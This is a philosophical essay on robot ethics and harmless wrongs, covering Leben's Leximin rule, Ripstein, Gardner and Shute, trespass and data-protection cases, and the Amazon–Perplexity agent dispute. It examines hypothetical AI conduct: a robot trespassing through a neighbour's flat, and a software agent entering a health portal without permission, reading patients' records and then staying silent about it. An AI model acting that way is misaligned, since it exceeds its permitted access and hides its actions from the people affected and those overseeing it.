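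The drawback of measuring from the prior state is that it ignores how people got what they have. Suppose a visitor pockets the woman's food money, worth 10 units to either of them, and an hour later the robot could take it back from his coat. Returning the money gives her +10 and him −10, while leaving it gives both of them 0, so the engine leaves it. The designers can get the right answer by measuring from before the theft, but to know they should start there, they have to judge that the money was hers.

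### Maximin, ties and Leximin

The economist John Harsanyi disagreed with Rawls, arguing that a self-interested person in the original position would maximise her expected gain. Leben illustrates the dispute with six people. They can have 10 units each, or one of them can have 120 and the rest nothing. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the six can expect 120 ÷ 6, or 20 units, from the unequal distribution, so on Harsanyi's reasoning she should choose it.

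Leben accepts the arithmetic but denies that she would know enough to do it. In his version of the original position, as in Rawls's, people do not know how many others receive each amount. The number of people with nothing might be five or five million, so she cannot work out her chances and should play safe. The case for Maximin then depends on how much information people in the original position have, and a follower of Harsanyi would make a different assumption about that. Leben therefore adds a second argument, that Maximin leads to cooperation in all the games he considers and maximising the total does not.

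Leben breaks ties in Maximin with a rule called Leximin. If the lowest values are equal, the machine deletes one of them from each action and compares the lowest values that remain. It repeats this until one action is better. If no values remain, the actions are equally good and the machine chooses at random.

The instruction to delete only one value matters because deleting every tied value can change the decision. Suppose a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards a sixth, and each death counts as −99. Doing nothing gives (0, −99, −99, −99, −99, −99), and diverting the trolley gives (−99, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). Both have a minimum of −99. Deleting every −99 would leave only zeros, and the machine would toss a coin. If it deletes one −99 from each list, the minimums are −99 for doing nothing and 0 for diverting, so it diverts the trolley. Leben had earlier defended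 the version that deletes every tied value, and he still thinks Rawls would have preferred it. He changed his mind because that version can rank (1, 2, 2) and (1, 1, 2) equally, although the first is better for one person and worse for nobody.

Under Leximin, the number of people harmed matters only when the losses are equal. If the single person would lose 100 units and each of the five would lose 99, the machine would let the five bear the loss, and it would do the same if there were five thousand of them.

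Leben extends the rule to sequences of actions by treating moments in time as he treats people. The engine lists the lowest value at each step and avoids a path with a very bad step, even if the path ends well. This keeps a machine from putting people through something terrible for a later benefit. It would also stop a care robot from offering exercises that leave the woman sore on Monday (−1) but walking better by Friday (+20), because doing nothing gives 0 on both days. She would have to tell the robot that she accepts the soreness to get the exercises.

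### Consent as a correction to the figures

Leben imagines a robot shop clerk that refuses to sell cigarettes because each packet slightly lowers the customer's chance of survival. To avoid this, the engine needs to accept corrections. By default, it weights primary goods equally and ranks them above everything else, but a customer who prefers smoking to long-term health can reverse the order. Consent here is information about a person's preferences, whereas people in law and medicine usually think of it as permission.

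If there is time, the machine must confirm the preference, which the person may express in speech, in writing or by implication. It checks whether anyone is forcing her, whether she is a minor, drunk or cognitively impaired, and whether she knows enough about the matter. The checks become stricter as the possible loss grows. Leben would let a robot tattooist cover a client's face with a spider, but only after steps such as cognitive and blood tests, a waiting period and an online course about other people's regrets. If there is no time, as when a self-driving car is about to crash, the machine uses the default values.

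The correction works well for the woman who has told the robot not to comb her hair. The robot already knows her preference, so it can rank combing below leaving her alone, even if she would never notice. But hair is not a primary good, so her refusal would have no effect if people could only rearrange the goods on the list. The cigarette case suggests that Leben lets people add other concerns, since smoking isn't on the list either. But if the engine records anything people say they care about, a neighbour could lower his own score by objecting to the woman's visitors, and the disagreements that the short list was meant to prevent would return.

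### Lies, insults, exposure and property

Leben classifies deception as a loss of opportunity, because people need accurate information to pursue their goals. The robot's lie about the brother therefore causes the woman a loss, and the comfort it gives her does not offset it, since happiness is not on the list. If the engine records any loss at all, the robot will tell her the truth. But the loss is hard to measure when she would have done nothing differently. Statistics about careers and home ownership, which might show how much people lose by lacking an education, cannot measure the loss to one woman from one false belief.

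Insults are harder to classify. An insult that makes her give up managing her medicines damages her health. Leben's remarks on tattoos offer a hint about insults that only upset her, because he treats loss of self-esteem as one of the risks that call for careful consent. A designer could count a lasting blow to self-esteem as damage to health or opportunity. An evening of brooding probably would not qualify, and an insult she never hears would score zero.

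Respect might seem to fill the gap, since Leben argues, in discussing discrimination, that respect as an individual is also a primary good. People resent it when someone infers from their nationality or race what they must like or think, even if the guess is right. He reasons that a person nobody could tell apart from others could not have projects of her own, so she needs recognition as an individual whatever her aims are.

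This covers less than the word "respect" suggests. A robot that told the woman what she must think because of her religion would treat her as an interchangeable member of a group. But calling her stupid after watching her struggle with a pill box would be an insult to her in particular, and washing her in front of visitors need not involve any generalisation about groups. The argument also has a gap, because a person can put up with many careless generalisations without becoming indistinguishable from everyone else.

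Leben describes respect as a primary good but does not give it a score. Instead, to prevent discrimination, he would keep information about race, religion, sexual orientation and similar social facts away from the part of the machine that makes moral decisions. Without the facts it would need to discriminate, the machine cannot trade respect for some other benefit.

Property gets much less protection. Theft counts as harm if it takes essential resources, but Leben writes that wealth beyond these is "not even morally relevant". He concedes that this may sound strange but notes that it fits the common view that a state may tax the rich to help the poor. The idea fits less well with a robot in someone's home. If a hungry visitor arrives and the woman has silver spoons she doesn't need, giving them away yields +5 for the visitor and 0 for her. Unless she has told the robot to leave the spoons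 alone, under Leximin the robot gives them away.

### The short cut through the neighbour's flat

Suppose now the robot is fetching the woman's medicine from the lobby. Going through the neighbour's empty flat would get the medicine to her two minutes sooner than waiting for the lift, which is worth one unit of health. The neighbour would lose no health, opportunity or essential resources. With the woman's figure first, the changes are (+1, 0) if the robot enters the flat and (0, 0) if it waits.

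Both actions have a minimum of 0, so the robot deletes one zero from each, compares the remaining scores, 1 and 0, and goes in. If the two minutes were worth nothing to her, both actions would score (0, 0), and the robot would choose at random whether to trespass.

Different estimates of the benefit would not help. Leben proves that Leximin always ranks one action above another if it leaves somebody with more and nobody with less. The rule puts the figures for each action in order from lowest to highest and compares them in pairs. The better action never has the lower figure in a pair, so it wins at the first pair that differs. Leben considers this a merit of the rule, on the grounds that people ought to improve someone's position when they can do so without making anyone worse off. But it also means that Leximin requires any violation that takes nothing on the list from its victim and gives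 anyone else even the smallest gain in a listed good.

The consent step could change the result. If the robot asked the neighbour and he told it to stay out, his score for entry would fall below his score for waiting. But he is at work, the medicine is on its way, and Leben requires the step only if there is enough time. Leben also makes the checks stricter the more the person might lose. The neighbour's possible loss is scored as zero, so the checks are least strict here, even though the figures leave out what he might object to.

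The best reply open to Leben is to add privacy to the list. He comes close to doing so himself, naming privacy beside health, liberty and essential resources when he discusses how differently people weigh them. Suppose an entry without permission costs the neighbour 0.1 units:

| Situation | Robot enters (woman, neighbour) | Robot waits (woman, neighbour) | Leximin chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy does not count | (+1, 0) | (0, 0) | Entry |
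| Privacy counts | (+1, −0.1) | (0, 0) | Waiting |
| Privacy counts and her gain is far larger | (+1000, −0.1) | (0, 0) | Waiting |
| Privacy counts and waiting would damage her health | (0, −0.1) | (−2, 0) | Entry |

This is a considerable improvement. The designers do not have to find the exact value of privacy, because any loss to the neighbour, however small, rules out entering to bring her a gain. The robot may still enter to prevent a greater loss, which is what most people would want if she were having a heart attack. A machine that added up the scores would enter as soon as her gain was larger than 0.1.

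But the same feature makes the rule hard to use with risks. Leben measures changes in expected goods, so a tiny chance of injury counts as a tiny loss. Walking down the corridor with the medicine carries a tiny risk of knocking over another resident. If the medicine would only improve the woman's health, and staying put would make nobody worse off, the robot must stay put. Designers would have to round very small risks down to zero, and Leximin provides no threshold for doing so. Leben made much the same complaint about Asimov's First Law.

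Privacy also has to pass Leben's test, which admits only goods that people need in order to acquire anything else. He uses it to exclude cleanliness and sexual abstinence. It is easy to argue that people need some privacy, because anyone watched all day would find it hard to form their own plans or friendships. It is much harder to show that the neighbour has less of what he needs after a machine spends a minute in his empty flat. If the designers add privacy anyway because the visit seems wrong, they are fitting the list to their verdicts, and someone who thinks promiscuity is wrong could ask them to add sexual abstinence for the same reason.

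One addition to the list would not be enough. A robot that borrows the neighbour's spare umbrella from the landing learns nothing about him and enters no private space, and most people's umbrellas are not essential resources. To stop it, the designers would need a further entry for control over one's belongings.

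## Trespass and the case for wrongs that harm no one

If a designer adds privacy to the list because of the flat, and control over belongings because of the umbrella, they have already decided that both acts are wrong. It would be simpler to accept that some acts wrong people without harming them. The legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein gives the best-known argument for this in *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006), where he urges liberals to abandon Mill's principle.

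His example is an unusually careful intruder. While you are out, he lets himself into your home without damaging the lock, naps in your bed and leaves. He wears a hairnet and lays his own sheets over yours, and nobody ever finds out. The argument goes like this:

1. The nap leaves you no worse off and damages nothing in which you have a stake.
2. On any plausible definition, then, the intruder has not harmed you.
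3. He has wronged you.
4. So some wrongs are not harms, and something other than harm makes them wrong.

Ripstein adds that a liberal state may punish the intruder, which makes the case an objection to the harm principle too. A robot's designers can ignore punishment, because they only need to know whether the robot may go in. Few people deny that the intruder wronged you, so defenders of harm-based views usually dispute the claim that he damaged nothing, or look for harm beyond this one visit.

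### Authority over body and property

Ripstein replaces the harm principle with what he calls the sovereignty principle, after Mill's own remark that over his body and mind "the individual is sovereign". It draws on Immanuel Kant's idea of freedom as independence from other people's choices. You are free in this sense if you decide which purposes to pursue. You pursue them with your body and your belongings, so anyone who uses these without your permission puts them to purposes you have not chosen. The intruder did that with your bed, although he left it exactly as he found it.

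The principle also explains why some losses are not wrongs. If a rival opens a shop across the road and takes half your customers, you may be much worse off, but your shop is still yours to run. Likewise, the visitor who stops doing the old woman's shopping leaves her worse off without taking over anything that is hers.

In a later book Ripstein writes of authority instead of sovereignty, a change the legal philosopher John Gardner discusses in *Ripstein on Private Authority*. Gardner explains this authority as a power to change what other people may do by saying so. Once the woman has told the robot not to comb her hair, combing it is wrong because she said so, no matter how much better she would look. The duties that follow require others to keep off but don't require anyone to help, so a robot that followed only these duties could stand and watch after she had fallen.

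Gardner and Ripstein disagree about what justifies this authority. On Gardner's reading, Ripstein thinks there is no independent fact about what others should do with your body or property, so nobody can defend your authority by showing that your decisions match such facts. Gardner replies that people make unwise decisions about what is theirs, such as getting a giant squid tattooed across the whole face, and that those decisions still determine what others may do. He would justify owners' authority by the effects of the property system as a whole. Some owners leave good homes empty, but if people use things better overall when owners decide than under any other arrangement, that is a reason to let owners decide.

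Gardner and Ripstein would both keep the intruder out of your bed, but they might disagree about a new law that let medical robots cross empty flats. Gardner could support the law if it made life better for everyone, whereas Ripstein would have to explain why it didn't make people's homes serve purposes they had not chosen. Until the law changed, neither view would let a robot exempt itself from the rule against trespass.

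Authority may not be enough by itself. *Harm, Sovereignty, and Prohibition* (Tadros, 2011) concludes that a sound principle for the criminal law must draw on both harm and sovereignty. Harm cannot explain why the law may protect a person's decision to sacrifice himself for someone else, since whoever stops him may leave him better off. But if sovereignty were the only ground, the law could protect people from injury only where the injury interfered with their sovereignty. Tadros finds this especially unattractive for people who lack the capacity to govern themselves. The woman in the robot's care may be such a person once she has dementia. If she can no longer form purposes, it is hard to say that the robot overrides them when it handles her roughly, but the bruises are just as bad for her.

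### A violation that the victim never discovers

Gardner and Shute (2000), in *The Wrongness of Rape*, describe a man who rapes a woman while she is unconscious. She suffers no injury and never learns of it. He tells nobody, and soon afterwards he dies in an accident that would have happened anyway. Gardner and Shute define harm as a change for the worse in someone's prospects, so by their definition the rape harmed nobody. They still consider it a serious wrong, and they think the case, though rare, is central to understanding the offence.

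Gardner and Shute's main argument starts from victims who do know what was done to them. These victims may feel humiliated, blame themselves or lose their trust in other people, and these reactions often do terrible damage. Gardner and Shute point out that the reactions are reasonable, which they could be only if the act was already wrong. If the act were wrong only because it distressed the victim, she would have had no reason to be distressed. So the distress makes the wrong worse, but it can't be the reason the act is wrong.

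The same reasoning applies to the neighbour who finds out about the robot and no longer feels at ease at home. If his unease is reasonable, something the robot did must justify it, and the robot did the same thing in the version where he never finds out. A hedonist could answer that unease, like a headache, is bad whether or not it is reasonable. That is true, but it would make the neighbour's complaint no stronger than that of a man who feels uneasy because the robot is green.

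*Rethinking the wrong of rape* (2021) disputes the example. It argues that Gardner and Shute rely on an outdated conception of trauma, which fails to distinguish a victim's later judgments about what happened from the nervous system's automatic responses to threat. If an unconscious person's body can respond in this way, the rape Gardner and Shute describe may not be harmless. This is a serious objection to their description of rape, and it also means that some of the damage doesn't depend on what the victim thinks. It gives less support to the view that all wrongs are harms, because the neighbour is at his office when the robot crosses his flat and his nervous system has nothing to respond to.

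Gardner and Shute think the man in their case wronged the woman by treating a person as a thing to be used, not by misusing her property. They argue that people are partly their bodies and do not own them as they own houses. Property matters mainly because of what people can do with it, so if her body were merely her property, he could claim to have made use of a thing that was lying idle.

Gardner and Shute explain wrongs against property quite differently. They imagine an estate agent who has the keys to a client's house. While the client is on holiday, the agent takes some old clothes from the attic and gives them to a charity shop. The client had forgotten the clothes, had no use for them and never finds out. The agent still violated the client's right, but Gardner and Shute argue that the client has this right only because everyone benefits from a system in which people keep control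 of what they hold.

On this account, the robot that combs the sleeping woman's hair and the robot that crosses the neighbour's flat do wrong for different reasons. Only the rule about the flat depends on how well a system of property works, and people could redraw that rule. Ripstein treats both as violations of one kind of authority, which is simpler, but Gardner and Shute better explain why most people would rather learn that a stranger had slept in their bed than that he had stroked their hair.

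### Whether control is an interest

Feinberg's followers can reply that people have an interest in controlling their homes, and that the nap sets back that interest. Edwards reads Feinberg this way in *Harm Principles*, a 2015 article on the different forms the harm principle can take. On his reading, a trespass that the owner never notices can set back one of the owner's interests without affecting their prospects.

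This reply keeps the claim that every wrong is a harm, but the setback exists only if the owner did not give permission, just as it does when the utility function includes a value for control. Anyone calculating the harm must therefore already know whether the visit was a wrong.

According to Edwards, the philosopher Joseph Raz counts people as harmed if they end up worse off than they were or than they are entitled to be. On this definition, every rights violation is a harm if having one's rights violated is itself a way of being worse off. The legal philosopher Antony Duff objects to stretching the definition this way. He says the harm principle becomes vacuous if its defenders widen the definition of harm whenever they meet a wrong they want to punish.

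A better version of the reply is that people's general need for control over their homes could give them a right to decide who comes in. Interests would then explain the right even when a particular violation damaged none of them, and the indifferent neighbour could have the right for the same reason as everyone else. But anyone who gives this reply accepts that the single undiscovered visit is a wrong and not a harm, which is what Ripstein set out to prove.

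### Harm from a general permission

Another way to connect the nap with harm is to ask what would happen if everyone were free to do the same. Gardner and Shute argue that if the law allowed violations that the victim never discovers, there would be more violations, and people would have good reason to fear them. That would be harmful, so a ban satisfies the harm principle even though some of the acts it covers harm nobody.

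Edwards applies the argument to trespass by comparing a world where the law forbids all trespass with one where it forbids only trespass that causes harm. In the second world, some people would enter homes that they would have left alone in the first, and a few would make mistakes, for instance about whether the owner was on holiday. Some residents would spend money on better locks, and those who couldn't afford them would feel less at ease at home. The second world would therefore probably contain more harm.

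Gardner and Shute offer this as a reason for the law to forbid the acts, not as an explanation of why they are wrong. Someone could go further and say that an act is wrong if general permission to do it would be harmful. That would concede that the nap itself harmed nobody, and it would make your complaint against the intruder rather indirect, since he would have wronged you by breaking a rule that protects people in general. Ripstein objects that such accounts miss the wrong one person does to another.

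The objection has some force when one man takes one nap, but less against a designer's choice of rules, because whatever a designer allows one robot to do, every copy may do as well. Suppose that 100,000 robots each take a short cut through an empty flat once a day, and that residents discover one visit in a thousand. Residents would then discover 100 visits a day. People would soon learn that machines walk through empty homes, and residents would have the fears and expenses that Edwards describes, so the designer could hardly defend the rule by saying that each visit was harmless.

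But the argument depends on people finding out. A company could keep its rule secret and improve its robots until nobody noticed a visit, with sensors good enough to avoid the mistakes that human trespassers make. The visits would then cause no fear and no spending on locks. Anyone who objected to the visits only because of the effects of general permission would have to withdraw the objection as the robots got better at hiding. On Ripstein's view the company's conduct would be no better than before, and most residents would surely agree if they could be asked.

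### Several harm principles

Edwards also argues that the nap refutes fewer principles than Ripstein supposes, because writers use "the harm principle" for several different claims. Some make harm a necessary condition for a ban, while others treat it as one good reason among several. Writers also disagree about whether the harm that matters is in the act itself, in what would happen without a ban, or only in what legislators aim to prevent.

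| Version of the principle | Does the nap refute it? |
|---|---|
| The law may forbid only acts that are harmful | Yes, if the state may punish the nap |
| The law may forbid an act only if the ban will probably prevent harm (Simester and von Hirsch) | No, if a ban on all trespass prevents harm |
| The state may coerce people only in order to prevent harm to others (Mill) | No, if legislators ban all trespass for that purpose |
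| Preventing harm to others is always a good reason for a ban, though there may be other good reasons (Feinberg) | No, because another reason may be enough |

Edwards defends a principle he finds in the work of the legal theorists Andrew Simester and Andreas von Hirsch, that a ban must be likely to prevent harm. He believes the nap case does not refute it, because a law against all trespass would probably prevent some harm, for the reasons given in his comparison of two worlds. He mentions another possible defence, which counts creating an unjustified risk as harm. Even a very careful intruder might misjudge and frighten someone badly, and a nap is a poor reason for taking that risk.

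Edwards still grants Ripstein the main point by accepting that the nap is a harmless wrong. He saves the harm principle by limiting it to what the law may forbid, and he says that it doesn't explain what makes any act wrong. The principle even has to be supplemented by such an explanation. A ban on picking daisies would prevent a few back injuries and allergic reactions, so it would be allowed if preventing some harm were enough. Edwards therefore suggests adding other conditions, for example that the forbidden act must be morally wrong and that no better means of preventing the harm is available.

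One argument Edwards sketches for requiring harm is that criminal law is a clumsy tool. Prison damages people in ways that no judge can control, families suffer for what one member did, and courts convict some innocent people. On this argument, a legislature that uses such a tool has to prevent harm in return. Edwards even doubts whether we could rightly stop a group of people who trespass at night without any risk of detection or harm, if stopping them would probably do them and their families undeserved harm.

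None of this applies to a rule that restricts only a robot, so a designer could accept everything Edwards writes about criminal law and still forbid the robot outright from committing harmless wrongs. The designer would only need to judge that the act wrongs someone and that the rule wouldn't have unacceptable effects, such as keeping medicine from a patient who needs it immediately.

### Violations without damage in the courts

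Courts have had to decide for centuries whether a person can complain of a violation that did no damage. Their answers don't prove anything about morality, but they show that people can work with the distinction. Even Keating (2007), in *Personal Inviolability and "Private Law"*, who criticises Ripstein's theory of private law at length, agrees with him in separating torts that depend on harm, such as accidental injury through carelessness, from torts that depend on a right, such as trespass. (A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can sue.)

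In *Dougherty v. Stepp* (1835), the defendant went onto the plaintiff's unfenced land with a surveyor and measured part of it, claiming it as his own. He marked no trees and cut no bushes. The trial judge thought this was not a trespass, but the Supreme Court of North Carolina disagreed. It held that any unauthorised entry on another person's land is a trespass, and that the law infers some damage from it, even if only trampled grass.

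Either side could cite the grass. Someone who thinks a wrong requires harm will say that the court looked for damage because it thought damage necessary. But if judges infer damage from every entry, whatever the evidence, the requirement makes no difference to the result. The case also differs from the nap because the defendant claimed to own the land, and an owner who ignores such claims may find his title harder to defend later. So this owner had something tangible at stake.

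A much later American case is closer to the robot's short cut. In *Jacque v. Steenberg Homes* (1997), a couple refused to let a company deliver a mobile home across their snow-covered field, but the company's crew crossed it anyway. A jury awarded the couple one dollar in nominal damages, a token sum that recognises a violation without loss, and $100,000 in punitive damages. The trial judge struck out the larger award, but the Supreme Court of Wisconsin restored it. The court was concerned that a right to keep people off one's land would mean little if nobody enforced it.

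Gardner and Shute cite trespass, libel and breach of contract as wrongs for which people can sue without having suffered harm. They explain this as they explain the rule about the attic clothes, arguing that if the courts ignored such violations, people would lose respect for property, reputation and promises, and everyone would suffer. Ripstein can explain the courts' awards more directly, as a response to the violation of the owner's authority.

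His explanation fits land better than other property. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a former Intel employee had sent six rounds of emails criticizing the company to thousands of its staff over about two years. He continued after Intel told him to stop, so it sued him for trespass to chattels, meaning interference with movable property, in this case its computers. The Supreme Court of California ruled against Intel, four to three, because the emails had neither damaged the computers nor impaired their functioning. The time employees lost reading and discussing the emails did not count as damage to the computers.

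Under the Californian rule, a man probably could not sue if a neighbour's robot borrowed his umbrella for five minutes and returned it dry, but he could sue the robot's owner if it walked through his flat for just as long. *Property and Projection*, an article in the Harvard Law Review, reports a similar gap for buildings. Two American courts refused to help owners after other people projected light onto their walls, reasoning that light is intangible and that the projections had caused no economic harm.

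If only authority over property mattered, it would be hard to see why a field deserves more protection than a computer or a wall. The differences are easier to understand on Gardner's view, because a strict rule may do more good in one area than in another. Boundaries on land are fairly easy to respect, whereas treating every unwelcome email as a trespass would interfere with much ordinary communication. Ripstein could reply that the courts got those cases wrong, but he would then need to explain which uses of another person's things are serious enough to count as trespass.

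European data protection law separates the violation from the damage more openly. In *UI v Österreichische Post* (2023), the Austrian postal service had used an algorithm to estimate people's political sympathies and had linked one man with a party whose views offended him. It had not shared the estimate with anyone. He asked for €1,000 for his distress. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that, to receive compensation, a claimant must show damage caused by a breach of the General Data Protection Regulation, not just the breach itself. But it added that national courts may not reject claims because the damage is too slight.

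The court has since had to decide what counts as damage. In December 2023, in a case about a cyberattack on Bulgaria's tax agency, it accepted that fear of future misuse can count. A month later it ruled on a case about a German electronics shop whose staff had given a customer's papers to the wrong person and recovered them within about half an hour. It held that a purely hypothetical risk is not damage if nobody has read the data. In October 2024, in a case about Bulgaria's commercial register, it ruled that even a short loss of control over one's data can be damage if the person shows she actually suffered it.

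The last ruling brings the court close to the reply that control is itself an interest. The court still requires claimants to show something beyond the breach, although it has become difficult to say what. Compensation is also only one remedy. People can complain to a data protection authority, which can impose a fine without proof that anyone suffered damage. The regulation therefore protects people against harmless violations but reserves compensation for those who have lost something. A machine's designers could likewise separate the question of whether an act violates someone's rights from the question of whether it harms them.

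### Software agents on other people's computers

Like the robot in the flat, a software agent that enters a computer system without permission may read a few pages and change nothing. The main American law on such entries, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids certain kinds of intentional access to computers without authorisation. To sue under it, a company generally has to show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. The cost of responding to an entry can count towards that sum, so a company may acquire a claim by investigating an intrusion that did no other damage, but it has no such claim if it never discovers the intrusion.

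The best-known dispute about AI agents under this law is between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity. Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon through a customer's own account at the customer's request. According to the National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website*, Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products were not welcome in the store. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and to stay on the public parts of the site. Amazon alleged that the assistant did neither, and that Amazon could not tell it from a human customer.

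Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. In March 2026 a federal judge in California, Maxine Chesney, ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems, ruling that customers' permission could not replace Amazon's. The Ninth Circuit suspended the order before it took effect and set it aside on 4 August, holding that Amazon was unlikely to win under the federal act or a similar Californian one. Mondaq's *Who's Really At The Keyboard?* (2026) quotes the court's description of the agent as "a tool, not a person, for statutory purposes". The court concluded that the customer, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers, because the customer's browser communicated with them, while Perplexity's servers received screenshots from the customer's device and sent back instructions.

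The court thus decided who had entered, but left open whether an entry against Amazon's wishes wrongs Amazon if it causes no loss. Amazon may also have other claims, such as breach of contract. Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but in September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case went back to the lower court, where Amazon amended its suit. By 1 December, a judge had thrown out part of the amended suit but allowed the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to go ahead (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026).

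It is unclear what Amazon lost. *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (Jones Day, 2026) reports Perplexity's argument that Amazon wanted to suppress a rival product that undermines its advertising and its efforts to sell customers more. If Amazon lost only advertising revenue and sales, it resembles the shopkeeper whose customers go across the road. It would be worse off, but on Ripstein's view nobody would have wronged it. Amazon also complained that the assistant sent private account information to Perplexity's servers. That risk falls mainly on customers, who chose to use the assistant, though perhaps without understanding what it sent.

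Amazon's remaining complaint is about control, because the assistant came in after Amazon had refused permission. On the authority view, that can be a wrong even without any loss. But the customers had given permission for their own accounts, and Ripstein's principle does not by itself settle whose permission counts when an account belongs to one party and the computers to another. When a tenant invites a guest whom the landlord has banned, people settle the dispute by looking at the lease. Amazon's better argument is that, whatever the limits of its authority, it could not use that authority to refuse an agent it couldn't identify.

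A case with more sensitive information would be harder to settle by asking who lost something. Suppose a software agent has to find out why the old woman's prescription is late. It enters a public health portal without permission, reads several hundred patients' records until it finds hers, and changes nothing. She benefits because her medicine arrives sooner, and the other patients lose no money or treatment. She might have given permission for her own record, but she had no authority over theirs.

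The portal's operator could complain that the agent entered its system without permission, and the patients could complain that it read information that was theirs to disclose. In the European Union, a data protection authority could investigate the breach even if no patient had suffered. The patients could claim compensation only if they had suffered damage, and most would have none to show until they learned of the breach and began to worry. If the designers had told the agent only to keep such damage low, its best course after entering would be to say nothing. To prevent that, they would need one rule against entering without permission and another requiring the agent to report it if it did, even though the report would cause the patients' only distress.

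## Harm as whatever people perceive as harm

Designers who cannot decide whether an unnoticed visit harms the neighbour could describe the visit to a few hundred members of the public, ask whether it harms anyone, and train the robot on the answers. That would put the perception view into practice, because on that view the public's answers settle whether the visit was harmful. On the counterfactual and interest views, the public could be mistaken.

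The view draws on a psychological theory set out by Schein and Gray in *The theory of dyadic morality* (2017). They hold that people judge an act wrong when they perceive an intentional agent damaging a vulnerable victim, and that people who already think an act is wrong tend to see a victim. Schein and Gray call these two processes the "dyadic loop" and use it to explain how people acquire moral views and why groups polarise. They accept that people hold many different values, but deny that anyone intuitively sees a wrong as harmless. *The Moral Domain* (2025), a handbook chapter, also traces people's sense of right and wrong to intuitive perceptions of harm, which vary with culture.

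This theory describes how people judge, and it does not imply that the victims they perceive exist. A designer could accept all of it as psychology and still define harm as a loss of welfare. The perception view also requires that these judgments determine what counts as harm.

### Do people believe that nobody was hurt?

Gray, Schein and Ward tested the theory in *The Myth of Harmless Wrongs in Moral Cognition* (2014) with five experiments on acts that seem to have no victim, such as having sex with a corpse or covering a Bible with faeces. People tended to report victims anyway, especially when they had to answer quickly. In other experiments, such acts brought ideas of harm to mind and made people perceive more suffering afterwards. The effect of time pressure matters most because if people invented victims only to defend a verdict they had already reached, they should have found fewer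 when they had no time to think.

The main evidence on the other side comes from interviews about a story in which a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, sleep together once while on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. *Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000) reports the interviews, which were with 31 students at the University of Virginia. Whenever a student objected that the siblings might have a disabled child or damage their relationship, the interviewer pointed out that the story ruled this out. At the start, 20 per cent of the students thought the act was acceptable, and by the end 32 per cent did. Many of the others said that they couldn't explain why it was wrong but knew that it was. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt calls this moral dumbfounding and concludes that people condemn the siblings because of a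 flash of revulsion and look for reasons only afterwards.

If Schein and Gray are right, people who fully accept that nobody gets hurt should not object to what the siblings did, whereas on Haidt's theory many of them should still condemn it. The interviews can't be used to decide between the two theories unless the students believed the story.

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, asked 24 students to rate how believable they found the assurances in the story about the two siblings, from 0 to 100. The claim that the siblings would keep their secret scored 83 on average. The claim that their relationship would not suffer scored about 25, and the claim that there would be no bad consequences for them or those close to them scored 20.

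In a second study, Royzman and colleagues interviewed 28 students, of whom 21 disapproved of the act. The interviewer told most of these 21 that no harm had occurred or would occur. None of them changed their verdict, but they dropped most of their reasons, and 15 of the 21 chose the statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong, which is the usual test for dumbfounding. But when the interviewer then asked what they believed, all 21 said they could not accept that the act would have no bad consequences. Most of those asked about the contradiction said they had felt pressed to answer as if nobody was harmed.

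In a third study, Royzman and colleagues looked for people who were dumbfounded in the strict sense. Of 53 students, 14 believed that the siblings came to no harm and also held that breaking a moral norm is wrong only if it harms someone. Four of the 14 had still condemned the act. When interviewers pointed out the inconsistency, one withdrew her verdict, another gave up her principle, and a third explained that he had only been reporting what society thinks. That left one student out of 53, which the researchers describe as not significantly more than none. The comparison with zero proves little, since a single real case is enough to show that such dumbfounding exists, but dumbfounding would have to be much more common to support Haidt's theory.

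Royzman and colleagues' results are worse for Haidt than for Schein and Gray, but they don't fully support the harm theory. In the third study, 42 per cent of students said that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong even if nobody is harmed. These students are not dumbfounded, because they have a reason to condemn the siblings, but that reason doesn't involve a victim. A defender of the harm theory can point out that when Royzman and colleagues asked them for a deeper reason, about 70 per cent mentioned bad consequences for people in general. The rest may have thought that an act can be wrong without harming anyone.

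### Reasons people hold and reasons they use

People can agree with a reason that played no part in their decision. *Reasons or Rationalisations*, by McHugh, McGann and colleagues, gives the example of a man who decides not to swim because it is too much effort. When his friend adds that the beach will be crowded, he agrees, but the crowd had nothing to do with his decision. In the same way, someone who condemns the siblings out of disgust may agree, when asked, that their relationship will suffer.

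McHugh and colleagues therefore asked people to explain their verdict in their own words before asking about harm. Participants later chose one of three answers: nothing was wrong, the act was wrong and they could give a reason, or the act was wrong but they could not think of a reason. The researchers counted the last answer as dumbfounded. The table shows the number of dumbfounded people in each of their three studies under different rules for whom to include.

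| People included | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 20 of 110 | 21 of 111 | 88 of 502 |
| Those who agreed with neither a harm-based nor a norm-based reason (Royzman and colleagues' rule) | 0 of 14 | 2 of 20 | 9 of 84 |
| All except those who both agreed with such a reason and had mentioned it themselves | 8 of 52 | 9 of 61 | 52 of 294 |

Royzman and colleagues' rule seems to exclude too many people. In the largest study, 66 of the 125 participants who saw nothing wrong with the act had agreed with at least one reason for condemning it, so agreeing with a reason is weak evidence that it shaped someone's judgment. Even under that rule, a few dumbfounded people of the kind Haidt was looking for remain. The rule leaves 84 people in that study, of whom 59 saw nothing wrong with the act. The other 25 condemned it, although they accepted that it was harmless and did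 not think such acts inherently wrong, and 9 of the 25 could not give a reason.

McHugh and colleagues also tested whether people apply a principle against harm consistently, by asking whether boxing, contact sports and risky activities are wrong. Only one of the 111 people in the second study stated the principle, accepted it in the siblings' case and applied it consistently. On this evidence, they doubt that a general harm principle guides moral judgment. But hardly anyone believes that every activity with a risk of injury is wrong, and people can consistently object to the damage they expect in one family while accepting contact sports. The result counts against a very crude principle, but it doesn't undermine the claim that people who condemn an act usually see a victim.

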